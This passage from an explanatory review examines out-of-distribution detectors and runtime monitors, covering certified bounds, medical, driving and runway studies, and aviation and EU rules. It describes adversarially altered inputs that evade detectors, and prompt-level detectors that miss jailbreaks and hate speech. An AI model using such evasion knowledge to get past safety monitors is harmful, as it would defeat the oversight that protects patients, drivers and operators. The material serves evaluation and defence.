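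The gap also has to exist in the representation that the detector uses. The classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gave photographs of dogs and cats very similar features, even though the two sets of photographs don't overlap.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because benchmark data happen to have convenient properties, such as these gaps. UFCOD's results are consistent with this. UFCOD separates CIFAR-10 from house numbers well but barely beats guessing when separating it from CIFAR-100, which suggests that the features of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 overlap heavily. But an operator would learn this only after testing both kinds of unfamiliar image.

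### Certified bounds around a known outlier

Some detectors come with a different guarantee, a certificate that limits how confident the classifier can become if someone slightly changes a particular unfamiliar image. These detectors judge familiarity by the classifier's confidence, so they aren't geometric.

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) computes such certificates with a method called GOOD. It replaces every pixel value with an interval containing all the allowed changes, then passes the intervals through the network one layer at a time. Suppose a unit computes 2a − b, where a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3. Its largest value is 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1 and its smallest is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. At the last layer, the intervals give an upper limit on the network's confidence. Training lowers this limit around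 a collection of 50 million outside images.

In one example, a CIFAR-10 classifier receives a picture of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of its ten classes. The certificate guarantees that the classifier's confidence in every class stays below 22.7% as long as no pixel value changes by more than 1% of its range. A completely uncertain classifier would give each class 10%.

The table gives AUROCs for unaltered images, for images altered by the strongest attacks found, and for the worst case that the certificates allow. The allowed change to each pixel value is expressed as a share of its full range.

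| Familiar and unfamiliar data | Allowed change | Unaltered | Under attack | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers against CIFAR-10 | 3% | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.981 |
| Digits against clothing | 30% | 1.000 | 0.965 | 0.780 |
| Digits against letters | 30% | 0.990 | 0.538 | 0.033 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 1% | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |

The guarantee is excellent for house numbers but nearly worthless for the two near-OOD pairs. The true worst-case AUROC lies between the last two columns, because an attack gives an upper bound on it and a certificate gives a lower bound. For letters, these bounds are very far apart.

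Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, address a practical weakness of GOOD. Its intervals become too wide in deep networks, so it has to use shallow ones, which limits accuracy. Their method, ProoD, leaves the classifier unrestricted and adds a second, certifiable network that estimates the probability q that an input is familiar. It mixes the classifier's probabilities with equal probabilities for all K classes, giving weight q to the first and 1 − q to the second. The confidence therefore can't exceed

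q + (1 − q)/K.

With ten classes, certifying that q stays below 0.2 near an image guarantees that confidence there stays below 28%, even if an attacker completely controls the classifier's own output. ProoD also guarantees that confidence eventually falls as inputs move away from all the training data.

Neither method guarantees that the detector will recognise a new kind of unfamiliar input. An operator can compute the limit for any image, but if the limit is high, the image could be familiar or an outlier that the detector misses. Both methods also need many outside images for training, so neither suits the few-shot task.

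### Inputs built to evade a detector

Detectors without certificates can look reliable on ordinary images but fail badly when someone alters the images to evade them. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a large set of outside images. It had an AUROC of 0.976 for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, but changes of at most 1% per pixel value reduced this to 0.037. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) compares a range of detectors and concludes that a detector is very unlikely to withstand such small changes unless its training included deliberately altered images.

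Using distance doesn't automatically protect a detector against small changes to an image, because these can cause large changes in the image's features. If a change of size δ can never move the features by more than Lδ, it can't reduce the distance to the nearest reference by more than Lδ either. If the threshold is 1 and an unfamiliar image lies 3 units from its nearest reference, no change smaller than 2/L can bring it within the threshold. With L = 100, that is a total change of 0.02 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Spread over 3,072 values, it comes to less than a tenth of one brightness level each. Provable bounds on L for deep networks are often much larger than 100, which weakens the guarantee further.

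A failed attack is weak evidence that a detector is safe. Meinke and colleagues broke two published defences by adapting the attacks to them, and Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that vulnerable detectors can easily appear robust. The statistical tests discussed next don't cover this threat, because an attacker deliberately chooses inputs that the detector misses.

### Testing on a named set of outliers

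An operator who can collect examples of a particular kind of unfamiliar input can calculate an upper limit on the detector's miss rate for that kind. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of no misses in 300 independent trials would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. So after 300 trials without a miss, the operator can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%. One miss in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three misses raise it to about 2.6%. With no misses in 100 trials, the limit is about 3%.

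The operator has to fix the threshold before the test, and the trials have to be independent draws from the kind of input being tested. The test also requires 300 outliers, which is more than the hundred familiar images that the few-shot task allows.

The limit applies only to the kind of input tested. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) notes more generally that measured error stops predicting performance once inputs come from a different distribution. A detector that catches 300 shoes out of 300 could still miss every case of a new disease. Testing many kinds of outlier helps, but it would support a statistical claim about untested kinds only if the operator had drawn the tested kinds at random from all those that might appear, and benchmark datasets are not drawn that way.

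Checking the inputs that arrive in actual use avoids this problem, at least until those inputs change, but it measures how many accepted inputs are unfamiliar, not the detector's miss rate. If people check 300 randomly chosen accepted inputs and find them all familiar, then with 95% confidence fewer than 1% of accepted inputs are unfamiliar. The miss rate can still be high if unfamiliar inputs are rare. If one input in 200 is unfamiliar, a detector that never raises an alarm misses every unfamiliar input but still has a 22% chance of passing this check.

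## What happens when such detectors are used in medicine, driving and other high-stakes settings?

In applied tests, geometric detectors usually flag inputs from a new scanner or a different kind of tissue. They are much worse at flagging a new disease recorded with the usual equipment. Even a detector that flagged every unfamiliar input would miss many of a system's mistakes, because systems also make mistakes on familiar inputs.

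### Tissue slides, X-rays and skin lesions

*MaRS* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2026) compared nine detectors on three kinds of medical image. All nine used features from a small, frozen, general-purpose vision transformer.

Their own detector, MaRS, trains a small network to compress each familiar feature vector z and rebuild it as ẑ. Its score depends on the rebuilding error r = z − ẑ:

score = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r,

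where Σ is the covariance of the errors on familiar images. This is a Mahalanobis distance on the errors instead of the features.

The familiar data were small crops of dividing cells and their look-alikes for tissue, adult chest images for X-rays, and 1,535 images of non-melanocytic lesions for skin. The unfamiliar skin images showed melanocytic lesions, the group that includes moles and melanomas. The table gives AUROCs.

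| Unfamiliar images | MaRS | Length-normalised Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | Classifier confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue from another scanner | 0.934 | 0.926 | 0.909 | 0.467 |
| Tissue from other cancers or species | 0.834 | 0.838 | 0.801 | 0.489 |
| Cells from other medical applications | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.627 |
| Chest X-rays of children | 0.940 | 0.931 | 0.906 | 0.716 |
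| Melanocytic skin lesions | 0.592 | 0.572 | 0.574 | 0.490 |

The geometric scores work well when the equipment or the patients' age changes. None of the nine detectors does much better than guessing on skin lesions, the case that most resembles a disease missing from the familiar set. Di Salvo and colleagues point out that the familiar set for skin lesions is small and varied. But its 1,535 images are still about fifteen times as many as the few-shot task allows.

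MaRS has an advantage over the Mahalanobis detector because it needs no class labels. Its lead in accuracy is less convincing, since it averages 0.860 against 0.853 and is ahead in only three of the five tests. The researchers report the difference as statistically significant, but they counted five comparisons as fifteen by pairing three MaRS runs in each test with three copies of a single Mahalanobis result.

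Gutbrod and colleagues had already tested 24 detectors on the same tissue images, using features from a classifier trained on that tissue. Nearest neighbours scored 0.580 on the new scanner and 0.616 on other cancers and species with those features, compared with 0.909 and 0.801 with features from the frozen transformer. The two networks also differ in other ways, but we would expect this gap if training on a single domain makes a network insensitive to differences between domains.

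In Gutbrod and colleagues' videos of gallbladder surgery, the classifier was trained to name surgical instruments, and the detectors had to detect smoke from burnt tissue. The nearest-neighbour detector scored 0.341, which means it usually ranked smoky images as more familiar than clear ones. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that the network mainly encodes the instruments and little about the smoke around them.

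Classifier confidence was no better. The classifier's average confidence was 79% when it labelled a familiar image "grasper", but 94% when it gave the same label to images from robotic surgery on pigs, which it had never seen.

The highest-scoring detector combined Mahalanobis distances from many layers and averaged 0.961 on near-OOD inputs, but it learned how to weight the layers from real OOD examples. It also did much worse on tissue that came from the same scanner and laboratory as the familiar data but contained a different type of cell, so it seems to have detected changes in equipment more than changes in biology.

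Detector rankings on ordinary photographs didn't carry over to these medical images. Detectors based on class probabilities or logits tended to do better on ImageNet, while those based on features did better on the medical data. A clinic that chose the top detector on an ImageNet benchmark could easily end up with one of the worse ones for its own images. Results also varied a lot between medical tasks. On brain scans, nearest neighbours had an average near-OOD AUROC of 0.977.

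### Street scenes

Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) used Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, as the familiar data in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*. The unfamiliar images showed fog, rain, night scenes, obstacles on the road or Indian traffic.

The best detector fitted a normalizing flow to features from Grounding DINO, a network trained to find objects from text descriptions. The flow uses coupling layers, as did the flows that assigned higher likelihood to house numbers than to photographs when applied to raw pixels. On Grounding DINO's features, the flow had an AUROC of 0.95 for real obstacles, 0.99 for artificially inserted ones and 1.00 for thick artificial fog.

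The detector's FPR95, here the share of unfamiliar images it wrongly accepted, was zero for thick fog but 36% for light fog. It was at most 2% for artificial raindrops on the lens, but 35% for real rainy scenes without such drops. A benchmark that included only the artificial rain would have greatly overstated how well the detector handled bad weather.

The nearest-neighbour method did badly in this comparison, with an AUROC of 0.68 for real obstacles and 0.42 for artificial rain. But it used features from the network that labels the street scenes, so the methods differed in representation as well as scoring rule.

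Other results suggest that neither densities nor similarities always work better. With one of CLIP's networks, the average cosine similarity to the familiar images scored 0.94 on real obstacles, the same as a Gaussian mixture and better than a flow's 0.88. With Grounding DINO, average similarity scored 0.60 on inserted obstacles, compared with the flow's 0.99.

### Prompts to a language model

A language model turns each piece of text into vectors, called hidden states, which change from layer to layer. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) summarised these changes in nine numbers and used them to measure each text's Mahalanobis distance from a set of 200 to 250 familiar texts. The few-shot task has a similar amount of data, but Saghir chose the nine numbers using labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar text. The main experiments use a small model, Qwen3-0.6B.

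The first problem was that one existing detector, adapted to work on prompts, had apparently been measuring little more than the length of the text. Its AUROC for spam messages was 0.919, but this fell to 0.530 when Saghir compared only spam and ordinary messages of similar length. For jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model break its rules, it fell from 0.836 to 0.455.

Saghir's own distance did well on spam and jailbreaks after length matching, with AUROCs of 0.848 and 0.850, although the jailbreak result was inconclusive on fresh examples. On hate speech, its rankings were more often wrong than right, with an AUROC of 0.444 on fresh examples. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same nine features, so the features contained useful information that distance from the familiar texts failed to capture.

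Hateful texts can be closer on average to the reference centre than familiar texts, even when their own centre is farther away, because a group's average squared distance from the reference centre equals the squared distance of the group's own centre plus the group's spread. Suppose familiar texts are centred on the reference and have a spread of 9, so their average squared distance is 9. If hateful texts have a centre 2 units away but a spread of only 3, their average is 4 + 3 = 7. Density models failed on house numbers for much the same reason, since the house numbers formed a tight cluster inside a wide one.

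To test this, Saghir adjusted the spread of the unfamiliar features to match that of the familiar ones, without moving their centre. The AUROC for hate speech rose from 0.444 to 0.545. For spam, which was more spread out than ordinary messages, it fell from 0.742 to 0.636. An operator couldn't use this adjustment to fix a detector, because it requires knowing which texts are unfamiliar.

The backward ranking also appeared on a new set of toxic comments (0.467) and on ironic tweets (0.435). In ten earlier tests, the distance did better than guessing in five and was inconclusive in the other five, so the ranking isn't always backward. One independent researcher ran these experiments on models with at most 4 billion parameters, so larger models may well behave differently.

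Detection is difficult partly because harmful text need not be unusual. A hateful message that uses common words in common patterns may be much more familiar than a harmless question about a rare dialect. *Trust The Typical* (2026) also assumes that harmful prompts lie away from safe ones, but measures the distance with three separate sentence encoders instead of the model's own hidden states.

*AP-OOD* (2026) points out that averaging the vectors for a text's words can hide what makes the text unfamiliar. If half the vectors in a familiar text are 1 and half are −1, their average is 0. An unfamiliar text whose vectors are all 0 has the same average, so a detector that compares only these averages can't tell the two texts apart.

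*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) treats such distances as signs of how familiar an input is, not of how confident a model is in its answer. A language model can give a false answer even to an ordinary question.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, base a general objection on this distinction. Users want to stop a system's wrong outputs, and unfamiliarity is only a proxy for those. Even a perfect OOD detector would reject any correct answers the network gives on unfamiliar inputs and miss any errors it makes on familiar ones.

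Guérin and colleagues illustrate the first case by brightening CIFAR-10 test images. At a brightness factor of 2, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%. Flagging all of those images would discard about four correct answers for every error it stopped. It is also unclear whether the images should count as OOD, and they argue that any such boundary is subjective.

For the second case, they simulated a detector that flags every unfamiliar image and no familiar ones, and tested it with two networks on 27 sets of unfamiliar images. When the unfamiliar images came from new classes, this perfect detector usually missed more than 7% of the networks' errors. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones.

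The figure of 7% probably understates the problem, because these tests contain a far larger share of unfamiliar images than most real systems would receive. Suppose a network misclassifies 6.3% of familiar images and every image from a new class. In a test with 10,000 images of each kind, it makes 630 errors on familiar images and 10,000 on unfamiliar ones, so a detector that flags all the unfamiliar images and no others misses 6% of the errors. If only 100 of 10,000 images are unfamiliar, the network makes about 624 errors on familiar images and 100 on unfamiliar ones, and the same detector misses 86% of the errors.

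Guérin and colleagues propose testing detectors on whether they catch a model's wrong outputs, whether or not the input is out-of-distribution (OOD). *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set thresholds, adopts this criterion. Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors on catching errors and on detecting OOD inputs, and the two rankings differed. The detector that clearly caught the most errors, which draws boxes around the features of training images, did not stand out at detecting OOD inputs.

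They also suggest leaving misclassified training images out of the reference data, because a detector shouldn't learn to accept inputs that the network gets wrong. With this change, the box-based detector caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, and about 68% of its alarms were correct in both cases.

The objection is convincing about what operators want, but it is less clear that they can do without OOD detection. Testing whether a detector catches errors requires labelled examples of the inputs that cause them, and an operator usually has none for a disease or a camera that hasn't appeared yet. Guérin and colleagues accept that a network that must choose from a fixed list of classes is always wrong about an input from a new class, so a detector that flags such an input has caught an error.

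Networks also tend to make somewhat more errors on unfamiliar images even when the classes stay the same. Keser and colleagues used a detector built on Cityscapes to rank Indian street scenes by familiarity. They then tested how well a network trained on Cityscapes labelled the road, cars and other regions, measuring the average overlap between its regions and the true ones. The overlap was 43.6% on all the images and 49.4% on the most familiar quarter. This gain is useful, but it requires discarding three images in four. At the usual threshold, the same detector would have rejected almost all the Indian images, including many that the network labelled reasonably well.

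### Three monitors for a runway detector

Guérin also worked on what amounts to a partial reply. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, argue that a system needs several monitors because different ones catch different errors. They tested three on a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing:

- **Operating conditions:** this monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the limits the system was designed for.
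- **Image properties:** this monitor flags images whose brightness, colour saturation, entropy or number of edges is extreme compared with the training images.
- **Model behaviour:** this monitor flags detections whose values in the network's last layer lie outside boxes drawn around those of correct detections.

By this classification, most geometric detectors monitor the model's behaviour, because they use features from the network they monitor. Dario and colleagues use the term "OOD monitor" only for methods that use the input alone, so that an alarm can't be due to the network processing an ordinary image wrongly.

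They trained the network on 6,410 artificial images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. It made an error on 20.2% of the test images. The table, calculated from their results, shows how each monitor performed.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Images rejected | Rejected images that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20.5% | 22% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19.1% | 21% |
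| Model behaviour | 20% | 10.6% | 38% |
| All three | 48% | 40.8% | 24% |

Rejecting 19.1% of the images at random would catch about 19.1% of the errors. The image-property monitor rejected that share of the images and caught 20% of the errors, so it was barely better than chance on this test. The operating-conditions monitor did only slightly better. The model-behaviour monitor caught about twice as many errors as random rejection would have, which supports Guérin's original argument.

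The results reversed when the researchers damaged the images. With strong random noise added, the network made errors on 82% of them. The image-property monitor rejected every image, while the model-behaviour monitor caught only 6% of the errors. This is the study's best evidence for keeping an OOD monitor, because it shows that a monitor designed to catch errors can fail on the inputs that cause the most errors.

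The image-property monitor rejected nearly every image with light noise, although the network was right on 68% of them. With medium frosted blur, it caught only 16% of the errors. The monitor uses four simple measurements, so a distance in a good representation might do better, but Dario and colleagues didn't test one. They conclude that all three kinds of monitor still reject too many usable images for safety-critical systems.

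### How many alarms are real

Suppose 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%, far below the 30% in the earlier worked example. Out of 10,000 inputs, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 495, so only about 16% of its alarms are real.

A detector that catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and falsely flags 5% of familiar ones would be better than most of those in the applied studies. Its AUROC would be 0.99 if scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs both followed normal distributions with equal spread. If only one input in 1,000 were unfamiliar, about 2% of its alarms would be real.

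If 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, a detector needs a false-alarm rate just below 1% for half its alarms to be real. Catching 95% of the unfamiliar inputs at that rate requires an AUROC of almost 0.998. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%, an operator would also need at least 299 familiar calibration examples, about three times what the few-shot task supplies.

Video makes false alarms more frequent. A car camera that sends ten images a second to a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate triggers a false alarm every two seconds on average. Waiting for three alarms in a row before reacting would reduce this to roughly one every 13 minutes if the images were independent. But consecutive images are nearly identical, so one false alarm will probably be followed by others, and the real improvement would be much smaller.

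### What to do after an alarm

In the example with 590 alarms, the system has to respond about six times for each unfamiliar input it catches. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how burdensome each response is.

A clinic can usually cope with these false alarms. If the classifier withholds its answer on flagged images and a doctor reads them instead, the doctor reads 590 of the 10,000 images, or about 6%, and the classifier handles the rest. This no longer saves the doctor work if most images are flagged, as they might be after the clinic buys a new scanner. A doctor who finds nothing unusual in five out of six flagged images may also pay less attention to the next one.

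An alarm is more useful when it comes with other information, such as the classifier's confidence. *AT-CXR* (2025), a system for sorting chest X-rays, computes that confidence separately from a Mahalanobis distance based on measurements of each image. It passes the distance to a router that determines how the case is handled. Separating the two numbers could help because an unfamiliar X-ray may need a check of the equipment, while a familiar but ambiguous one needs a second opinion.

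A car can't just withhold its answer, because it has to keep steering. It could hand control to the driver, but the driver needs time to take over and may not be paying attention. It could also slow down or rely on another sensor. Each option has dangers, and a car that braked at every false alarm would endanger the traffic behind it. Keser and colleagues' detector also scores the whole image, so it can flag a scene as unusual but can't locate the obstacle.

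During an aircraft's approach, the fallback might be that the pilot lands without the system or abandons the landing. The three runway monitors together rejected about 41% of images, but how often the pilot would have to act also depends on which images were rejected. If the rejected images were scattered, the system could estimate the runway's position from the images before and after. If they all came from the same few airports, the system would be useless there. Dario and colleagues judged each image separately, so their test doesn't distinguish between these cases.

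*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends looking for shifts across many inputs as well as single unusual ones. Suppose a detector that normally flags 50 of every 1,000 inputs flags 100 instead. If the inputs are independent, chance typically moves the count by only about 7 either way, so something has almost certainly changed, even though no single alarm is reliable. The operator could then inspect the camera or collect new reference images without stopping the system at each alarm. The same review describes OOD detection as only one part of a monitor, which should also check the sensors, the flow of data, the model's response time and its outputs.

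### What regulators and standards ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest towards detailed guidance on AI in aircraft. The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) records that EASA published proposed specifications and guidance on trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the public had three months to comment, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026. The 2025 proposal doesn't bind manufacturers.

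Earlier EASA guidance on AI that learns from data introduces the concepts of learning assurance and the operational design domain. Learning assurance means evidence that developers chose the data and trained the model properly. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the AI component is meant to work, such as particular weather or times of day. A developer who has defined this domain can monitor some of these conditions directly, without measuring distance between images. For example, the runway system monitors the aircraft's position.

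It is hard to turn conditions such as "clear daylight" into limits on a neural network's inputs. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets high-level objectives but gives only limited guidance on this step. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is one way to fill this gap. A joint report by EASA and the company Daedalean treats OOD inputs as part of safety assessment, and discusses detecting them alongside runtime monitoring for a camera system that looks for other aircraft.

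The main document on AI safety for road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full international standard.

The EU's AI Act is broader and less specific. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 15 will require those systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example through backup and fail-safe plans. Article 14 will require that the people overseeing a system can detect and deal with anomalies. An OOD detector could help with both, but neither article mentions such detectors or sets a share of unfamiliar inputs they must catch. These requirements mostly don't apply directly to aircraft and road vehicles, for which the EU intends to introduce similar ones through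 each sector's own rules.
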